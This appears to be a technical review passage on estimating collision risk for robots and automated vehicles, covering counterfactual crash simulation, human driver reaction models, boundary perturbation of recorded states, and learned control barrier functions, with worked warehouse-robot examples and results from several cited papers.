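The simulated contacts also differed in type from the actual ones. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Only two of the simulated contacts were rear-end collisions, while 14 were angled collisions, in which one vehicle turns across or into the other's path. Only one actual contact was angled. Without the simulations, the record would contain almost no collisions of the type that operators are good at preventing.

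The procedure models reactions only after it finds an overlap, so modelled reactions can only remove contacts from the count. Suppose the operator takes over and swerves, and a driver about to pull out of a side street sees the swerve and stops. Without the takeover, the car would not have swerved, and the other driver might have pulled out. The replay keeps the driver's stop and finds no overlap, so the procedure doesn't model how the driver would have reacted without the swerve.

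In one case that Schwall and colleagues simulated, a vehicle came toward the Waymo car at night in the wrong lane. They assumed that the other driver would not react, and in the simulation the Waymo car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. They made this assumption because they judged from the circumstances that the driver was badly impaired or fatigued. This is plausible, but an alert driver might have swerved and avoided the collision.

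When the team did model a reaction, they used a single response for each situation to keep the model transparent and simple. Such a model predicts either a collision or none, while a safety critic needs the probability of one. For example, a worker is pushing a cart 80 centimetres behind a robot, and both are moving at 1 metre per second. The robot brakes, and the worker brakes equally hard after a reaction time of $t$ seconds, so the final gap is $0.8 - t$ metres. If reaction times of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds are equally likely, the cart hits the robot in two cases out of five, a risk of 40%. A model that always uses the average reaction time of 0.7 seconds predicts a gap of 10 centimetres and no collision.

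Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, did a similar calculation for 745,540 moments from recordings of cars following one another on an expressway in Nanjing. Laughter supposed that the car in front suddenly brakes, and tried all 27 combinations of three values each for how hard it brakes, how quickly the driver behind reacts and how hard that driver can brake. Among moments that look safe if both cars keep their speed, the share that would have ended in a collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4% across the combinations, even though the recorded positions and speeds were the same. The share was 6.1% with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and 38.7% with 1.5 seconds.

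Laughter then tested the formula against simulated drivers who react to the car in front. With a standard driver model's default settings, there were no collisions because the simulated drivers kept very large gaps. With a range of timid to aggressive drivers, 30.2% of 4,200 simulated braking events ended in contact. The formula had predicted only 16.5% because it assumed harder braking than the simulated drivers used. Neither figure comes from real drivers, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth. The formula was more useful for ranking situations by danger, with a correlation of 0.59 between the predicted and simulated minimum gaps.

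Real near-crashes give a firmer reference point because the human driver's reaction was recorded. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) took 38 cases in which another car cut in and the driver behind braked in time. They replaced the driver's braking with the response of two driver models in turn, both from a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation uses these models to help decide which collisions a "competent and careful" human could have prevented.

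One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. It starts to react only after the other car has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 1.15 seconds to perceive the risk and begin braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it is too sensitive to sideways movement. An engineer who used the late-braking model to label these recordings would wrongly mark three escapes as violations.

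The sample leaves out distracted drivers and those who steered away instead of braking. The car that cut in always repeats its recorded path, so only the driver behind can react.

The choice of driver model matters less when the outcome doesn't depend on the driver. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) used 34 real rear-end crashes to estimate how many a safety system would have prevented. The estimates for a system that warns the driver differed greatly between driver models built on different principles, but those for automatic emergency braking hardly changed. The warehouse engineers can likewise trust a simulated collision with a parked cart more than one with a worker who had a second to get out of the way.

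Newer methods for generating crashes try to make people's reactions more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which models how people respond in the moments before an impact. Its crashes resemble real ones in which parts of the vehicles are hit. This check is useful, but it covers only the mix of crashes, so a generator that produced every type of crash ten times too often would still pass.

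Test data can also rest on the same assumptions as the training data. *RISE* (2026) adds counterfactual driving scenes, called CounterDrive, to a driving model's training. The model's ability to rank dangerous scenes above safe ones rose from 0.49–0.52 to 0.93–0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the test scenes were counterfactual too. If the people in both sets react in the same unrealistic way, a model can learn that behaviour and still score well.

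Driverless cars now provide real outcomes for comparison, because no operator takes over and other people react to what the car really does. On its safety page, Waymo counts 57 rear-end crashes with a reported injury, 44% fewer than the 102 in its benchmark. At intersections it counts 10 injury crashes, compared with 262 in the benchmark. Researchers could use such records to check whether a model of human reactions predicts how often other drivers hit a Waymo car from behind.

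## Can recorded states be moved toward a safety boundary and labelled correctly?

The warehouse log has no states in which a robot is within 80 centimetres of a cart, and cautious swaps don't add any. *Boundary perturbation* creates such states by moving recorded ones near or past the edge of the safe set and then labelling them.

Relabelling and swapping both take the next state from a recording, which isn't always possible when engineers move a recorded state. If they only move the robot two metres toward a wall, they can shift its recorded next state by the same amount, as long as the floor is even. This is the same as moving the wall toward the robot, so it works up to first contact, as it did for the pallets. But if they also change the robot's speed or heading, no recorded next state fits, and they need a model of the motion or a label from another source.

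### The robot that can no longer stop

Suppose a log contains a robot driving at 2 metres per second toward a wall 3 metres away. The robot can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/(2b) = 4/4 = 1$ metre to stop. Engineers change its recorded position to 0.8 metres from the wall and keep its speed the same. In this new state, the robot isn't touching anything, but even with full braking it will hit the wall 0.55 seconds later, at 0.9 metres per second.

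Whether that state is "unsafe" depends on the question:

| Distance to the wall at 2 m/s | Violation now? | Can full braking still prevent one? | Does a policy that brakes only at 0.9 m hit the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 m | No | No | Yes |
| 0 m | Yes | No | Yes |

A safety critic has to answer the last question because it estimates risk under a particular policy. The third column is about the best possible policy. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) calls the states from which no policy can avoid failure the *backward reachable set*.

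Knowing that a state belongs to this set is enough to train a critic, since every policy will fail from there. Without discounting, the target is 1 for every action. With $\gamma = 0.97$ and ten steps a second, the target is 0.86 if the robot brakes fully and 0.91 if it keeps its speed. It is much less useful to know that a state is outside the set. At 1.5 metres, a good policy stops in time but the late-braking one doesn't, so a target of 0 would be wrong for the late-braking one.

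When the outcome depends on chance, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" may be the right label for a state. If the floor is damp on one day in ten, and damp halves the braking force, the stopping distance on those days is 2 metres instead of 1. At 1.5 metres, even the best driver then has a 10% risk of not stopping in time.

### Four sources of labels

The methods in this area get their labels from a known unsafe set, from rollouts in a dynamics model, from people, or from the distance to the recorded data. These labels have different meanings:

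| Source | What the label means | The robot at 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Known unsafe set | The state breaks the constraint now | Safe, because there is no contact |
| Rollouts in a dynamics model | A given policy breaks the constraint within the simulated time | Unsafe, if the rollout lasts at least 0.6 seconds and the model brakes realistically |
| Human judgement | The situation looks dangerous to a person | Probably safe in a still picture, probably unsafe in a video |
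| Distance from the recorded data | The log contains nothing similar | Unsafe, but so is an empty aisle where no robot has driven |

Labels based on distance from the data are the easiest to obtain, because they require no examples of violations, no specified constraint and no human input. Most work on this approach uses barrier functions.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* gives each state a score $B(x)$ that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside. It must also satisfy

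$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is an action } u \text{ with}\quad \dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which the score changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The score may fall quickly while it is high, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A controller that always picks such an action, and that varies smoothly enough with the state, never leaves the safe set.

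For the robot and the wall, a suitable score is the distance left after full braking, $B = d - v^2/4$. Its rate of change is $-v - vu/2$, where $u$ is the acceleration. With $\alpha(B)=B$ and a speed of 2 metres per second, the condition becomes $u \le B - 2$. At 3 metres the score is 2 and the robot may keep its speed. At 2 metres it must brake at half strength or more, and at 1 metre it must brake fully. At 0.8 metres the score is −0.2.

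Engineers use a barrier function to filter a controller's actions. At each moment, a small optimisation program takes the action the ordinary controller proposes and finds the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition. A barrier function doesn't estimate the risk of any particular policy, but learning one raises the same problem as training a critic, because the network needs examples from both sides of the boundary.

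### Learning a barrier from safe recordings

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn a barrier from safe demonstrations alone. They make their own negative examples, which they call contrastive states:

1. Train a network to predict the distribution of the demonstrator's actions in each state.
2. At each recorded state, draw random actions and look up how likely the demonstrator was to take them.
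3. If an action's probability density falls below a threshold, simulate it for one time step with a learned dynamics model, and label the resulting state unsafe.

The single step keeps the contrastive states close to the data, which makes them more informative for training. The loss then has three terms. Writing $[z]^+$ for $\max(0,z)$, and leaving out the weights and averages, they are

$$[\epsilon_1 - B(x_{\text{safe}})]^+ \;+\; [\epsilon_2 + B(x_{\text{contrast}})]^+ \;+\; [\epsilon_3 - \dot B(x_{\text{safe}},u_{\text{safe}}) - \alpha(B(x_{\text{safe}}))]^+ .$$

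The first pushes the score above zero at recorded states, and the second pushes it below zero at contrastive ones. The third makes every recorded action satisfy the barrier condition, so the filter permits whatever the demonstrators did. Small positive margins $\epsilon$ keep the network from learning a score of exactly zero.

The recordings must contain no state from which failure is unavoidable. Training on a log that ends just before the robot hits the wall would make the barrier classify 0.8 metres as safe.

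Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations, using only camera images as input. In one, a round robot crossed a room with a square obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drove around a corridor with four corners under a controller that could only go straight ahead. The figures are the share of time spent in collision or, in the room, out of bounds:

| Filter | Room | Corridor |
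|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Reject actions that the demonstrator was unlikely to take | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Reject actions on which several dynamics models disagree | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The table shows the last two filters at the best of three threshold settings. The filter based on the demonstrator's actions also changed the controller's commands 1.7 times as much as the barrier did in the room and 2.7 times as much in the corridor. Castañeda and colleagues point out that the barrier does not guarantee safety, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at a finite number of points.

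The room suits the method because its 5,000 recordings came from random motion, with every collision removed, and so probably covered most of the free floor. Nearly every position missing from them would then be either in the obstacle or out of bounds. The warehouse log, however, covers only the routes that robots happened to take, so much of what is missing from it is ordinary empty floor.

### Does unfamiliar mean unsafe?

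Even the contrastive states may be fairly similar to recorded ones. If the recorded robot is 3 metres from the wall and no driver in the log ever braked fully there, the method would label the state reached by full braking as unsafe. Yet after a tenth of a second of full braking, the robot would be 1 centimetre further back and 0.2 metres per second slower than in the recording, which is safer. If another recording includes a robot at about that place and speed, the network gets both safe and unsafe labels for nearly the same state.

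Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, found this problem when they tested in-distribution barriers on other tasks. They compared them with a plain barrier trained on truly safe and truly unsafe states, and with their own *conservative* barrier. The conservative barrier trains on the same true labels, plus a term that lowers the scores of states reached by random actions:

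$$\tau \ln \sum_{v} \exp\!\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big).$$

Here $x'_v$ is the state that the learned dynamics predict after random action $v$, and a small $\tau$ brings the expression close to the highest score. The term lowers the scores of unfamiliar states but does not require them to be negative, so an unfamiliar state next to many safe ones can keep a positive score.

The navigation results below are averages over two controllers trained by imitation. In Swimmer and Hopper, simulated bodies must move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and the maximum allowed cost is 1.

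| Filter | Navigation by position: collided / reached goal | Navigation by image: collided / reached goal | Swimmer cost | Hopper cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% / 94.9% | 29.0% / 95.0% | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| In-distribution | 1.7% / 8.7% | 12.0% / 97.0% | 5.10 | 2.23 |
| Plain, true labels | 0% / 94.5% | 11.0% / 73.0% | 2.34 | 0.39 |
| Conservative | 0% / 94.1% | 0% / 90.0% | 0.59 | 0.31 |

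With the in-distribution filter, the agent that navigated by position hardly ever reached its goal, and it collided in every run when it used a third controller that simply headed for the goal. Tabbara and Sibai attribute this to the dense data, in which the contrastive states of one trajectory overlap with the safe states of neighbouring trajectories. The image recordings are further apart, and the filter helped the two imitating controllers on that data.

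In Swimmer and Hopper, the in-distribution filter made the agents less safe than no filter. Tabbara and Sibai tried other thresholds and a larger network, but no combination brought the average cost below that of the unfiltered agents. When they labelled every state reached by a random action as unsafe, Swimmer's average cost rose to between 6.6 and 6.9.

The comparison is a little unfair because the conservative barrier learned from real violations, while in-distribution barriers are meant for people who have no violation data. The warehouse engineers have none, so they can't simply switch to the conservative barrier, even though it is the better method. They could borrow its idea of scoring unfamiliar states lower without labelling them as violations.

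Yang and Sibai compared the labels on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. The in-distribution method put unsafe labels among the expert's safe states. They also tested ROCBF, which labels the outermost recorded states as unsafe. This avoids the overlap but makes the filter very cautious. In a simple navigation task, ROCBF never collided but reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs.

Their own method uses the reason a state is missing from the log to judge whether it is unsafe. It assumes that the engineers know a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety, and that the expert followed this controller except where doing so was dangerous. A network learns to distinguish the states the controller visits from those the expert visited. The method labels a state unsafe if the controller would visit it and the expert didn't. The controller must then avoid the states labelled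 unsafe, and the comparison is repeated. In theory, an ideal version of this procedure recovers the backward reachable set, which contains the robot's state at 0.8 metres.

A simulated quadrotor that had to avoid the ground collided in 17.1% of runs when its filter was trained on these labels, compared with 65.7% for in-distribution labels and 1.5% for true labels. The method still mistakes some unfamiliar places for unsafe ones. In the navigation task, the expert's paths all passed close to an obstacle, and the network marked the empty space further out as unsafe. It would also mark a warehouse aisle as unsafe if the driver avoided it because it was noisy.

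Avoiding unfamiliar states is sensible for a filter meant to keep a robot where its model is reliable. But a critic trained on the same labels to predict crashes would instead learn the probability that the robot leaves the states covered by the data.

### The seconds before a crash

When a log contains crashes, the states just before them are the hard ones to label. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) label only the collision as unsafe. They leave the nine steps before it unlabelled because the driver might still have been able to stop during some of them.

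During training, their method fills in these labels. One network proposes the safest action it can find in an unlabelled state, and a dynamics model predicts the state that follows. The method labels the original state safe if the predicted state has a positive barrier score and resembles the labelled data, and unsafe otherwise. For the robot at 0.8 metres, full braking leads to a state 0.61 metres from the wall at 1.8 metres per second, which is also too close to stop in time. The unsafe label should therefore spread back from the wall to the point where full braking can no longer prevent a collision.

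The method still uses unfamiliarity, but only to avoid calling a state safe based on an unreliable score. This can make the barrier too cautious. The method also requires data that already contains collisions.

Yu and colleagues collected their data by manually driving a real robot among pedestrians for 40 minutes, about 25 of which ended in failures. The robot's speed limit was 0.22 metres per second, which presumably made this acceptable. In 30 test runs, their barrier succeeded in 93.3%, compared with 46.7% for a standard learned barrier and 86.7% for the best conventional planner. The difference from that planner is two runs. All of the failures came from pedestrians who moved in ways the training data didn't cover. Training also took the pedestrians' next positions from the recording whatever the robot did, so the pedestrians never react when the robot's action differs from the recorded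 one.

### Rollouts from the edge

Engineers can also start from a state already near the boundary and use a model to simulate the crossing, rather than editing the state. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) start with a hand-written barrier that is safe but too cautious, and train a network to correct it.

While the system runs, a program regularly simulates what the current learned controller would do next. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the program stores that state and hands control to a slower, more careful planner. Whenever the system comes within a set distance of the constraint, the program also simulates a controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. These simulations often break the constraint, supplying examples of violations that never happen to the real system.

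A whole-trajectory label is correct here, unlike for a relabelled recording, because the engineers can run a rollout with the policy whose risk they want to measure. If the outcome depends on chance, they can run it a hundred times from the same state and count the violations.

The paper's two experiments don't show how much the rollouts near the constraint help. In one, a simulated object had to stay below 3 metres per second. Training started from a hand-written barrier that allowed speeds only up to 2. The learned barrier recovered almost the full range, but the training loss gave the unsafe data a weight of zero. The other experiment, balancing a ball on a tilting beam, used unsafe data only from the regular simulations of the learned controller, not from the extra ones near the constraint.

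Dai and colleagues also assume an accurate model, but boundary perturbation puts new states where labels are most sensitive to model errors. If the engineers' model overestimates the robot's brakes by 30%, it predicts a stopping distance of 77 centimetres, and the robot at 0.8 metres is wrongly labelled safe. The same error would not change the label at 3 metres.

Models that predict camera images can fail in more ways. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, list drift and hallucination over long rollouts among the known problems, and warn that more realistic images don't necessarily make driving safer. Shorter rollouts drift less, but they must be long enough to reach the violation.

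### Asking people

Some constraints, such as not startling the worker, are easier to recognise than to write down. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which generates hypothetical trajectories for a person to label step by step as good, neutral or unsafe.

It first learns a model of the environment from recorded exploration. It then searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

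$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the model and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn. One looks for trajectories on which several copies of the reward network disagree, and another for trajectories unlike those already labelled. The other two look for the highest and the lowest predicted reward. High predictions expose behaviour that the network wrongly likes, and low ones produce more examples of danger.

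In the main safety test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner opposite the trap and almost never came near it, but in the test it started right beside the trap. ReQueST's network recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Two versions limited to queries about real trajectories recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

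In these experiments, a program with access to the true answers labelled the states instead of a person. The 100% result therefore shows that the search finds the trap, but not whether people can judge what it finds. For example, someone who sees a still picture of a robot 80 centimetres from a wall can't tell whether it can stop.

The navigation test also used $\lambda = 0$, which lets ReQueST generate states whether or not the agent could reach them. Reddy and colleagues designed the test so that this setting would work best. In a car-racing game, where training and testing began from the same kinds of situations, ReQueST did best when every trajectory had to follow the learned dynamics. Reddy and colleagues suggest that unrealistic scenes can be hard for a user to interpret and label.

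### From ChauffeurNet to CriticalScenes

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network to imitate about 60 days of human driving, which included hardly any mistakes to recover from. To add examples of recovery, they kept the start and end of recorded trajectories, shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the three points, so that the car drifts off course and comes back.

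ChauffeurNet discarded perturbed trajectories that curved too sharply to drive, but kept those that hit another car or left the road. Extra loss terms penalised overlap with other vehicles and off-road areas, so the labels came from the geometry of the scene. Perturbed examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones in training, to keep the network from learning to swerve.

Later work also had to decide what the other vehicles do. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) scores alternative trajectories as if nobody reacts to them. This introduces errors, so it uses the scores only for the short-term part of the cost. *PerlAD* (2026) predicts how others respond, which led to fewer collisions in its counterfactual tests, but it doesn't explicitly model extremely aggressive drivers. *CAT* (2023) changes the traffic instead of the learner's car. It generates vehicles that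 tend to collide with the learner and constrains their motion to what real traffic might do.

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, turn ordinary recordings into collision courses that a camera-based driving system can train on. They start from 53 recorded street scenes, which software has rebuilt as three-dimensional models with movable cars. For each new scene, the program does the following:

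1. Pick a point on the recording car's path, 5 to 15 seconds ahead.
2. Choose another car from the scene that the cameras saw from enough sides to draw it convincingly in its new position.
3. Plan a drivable path for that car, at 15 to 30 kilometres per hour, so that it reaches the point at the same moment as the recording car. If no such path exists, the program can park the car in the way.
4. Plan an escape for the recording car, by steering or by braking. If a head-on threat leaves no room to steer around it, discard the scene.
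5. Render the new camera images, repair visual defects and check the result.

Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible threat. The team selected 259 of these for variety and accepted 188 after automatic checks and visual inspection. All other traffic keeps its recorded motion.

Steps 3 and 4 test both sides of the boundary. The recorded driving would end in a collision, but a different response would still prevent it, so at the start of the scene the car is in the position of the robot at 1.5 metres. (The planner checks that a car could follow the escape path but doesn't model its full dynamics, so some escapes may be harder than they look.)

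The team trained two driving systems, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of the scenes mixed with ordinary recordings, then tested them in 2,000 simulated runs of a separate benchmark. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of manoeuvres, to which the team had added evasive ones. Adding these without the new training raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from the training. UniAD's collision rate barely fell, from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit fewer stationary cars but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones.

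SparseDrive's gain came with worse performance on ordinary recordings, where its average distance from the human driver's path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. The team also chose which version to report by its performance in simulated driving, which may make the result look better than it is.

A safety critic couldn't be trained on these scenes as they are, because the program chooses the other car's path based on its outcome, which creates hindsight bias. If one driver in a thousand pulls out in front of an approaching car but every generated driver does, the critic will learn to predict a crash at every junction. This bias affects planners less, because the correct response to a car that has pulled out doesn't depend on how often drivers do so.

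### Checking a moved state

Engineers should check that a moved state is physically consistent before adding it to the training data. As with swaps and imaginary pallets, they have to update logged distances and sensor readings to match. If the state includes past positions, as it did for the pedestrians in Yu and colleagues' experiment, they have to move those too, or the robot will seem to have jumped. Bodies must not overlap unless the row represents a collision.

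Rendered scenes need a further test, because a crash example teaches a driving system nothing useful if the system can't see the other car. Theocharous and colleagues checked whether the driving systems could detect the car that the program had moved. At distances of 5 to 35 metres, the systems detected it in about 95% to 96% of the images where nothing blocked the view.

A consistent state can still be unreachable. In a narrow dead-end aisle, a robot that sets off from the end wall and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared is moving at 1.8 metres per second after 0.8 metres. A row that shows it driving away from the wall at 2 metres per second at that point describes something that can't happen. Such a row does little harm if it is labelled correctly, beyond taking up some of the network's capacity, but people and models are more likely to mislabel situations that never occur.

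The robot must be able to reach the state after deployment, even if it never did so in the log. ReQueST's agent would have failed if it had queried only places it could easily reach from its training corner. Rollouts that start from recorded states meet this requirement automatically if the model is correct. Engineers can check an edited state by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to it from a recorded one.

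The label has to match what the critic predicts. For the robot at 0.8 metres, "no contact" is a correct violation label, and is wrong only if the engineers use it as the critic's target. For that target, they should either use the outcome of a rollout under the current policy or predict the next state and compute a one-step target from it.

Close to the boundary, the engineers may not know whether the robot will hit the wall. If its braking varies between 1.8 and 2.2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 2 metres per second varies between 0.91 and 1.11 metres. The engineers could leave out the states between those distances. Tabbara and Sibai did something similar in their navigation task, dropping all states in a band around the obstacle. But then the critic is not trained on the states where its accuracy matters most. If the engineers know how the braking varies from trip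 to trip, they can simulate many trips with different braking rates and use the share that end in a collision as the target. If all rates in the range are equally likely, a robot that starts full braking at 2 metres per second, 1 metre from the wall, gets a target of 0.5 before discounting.
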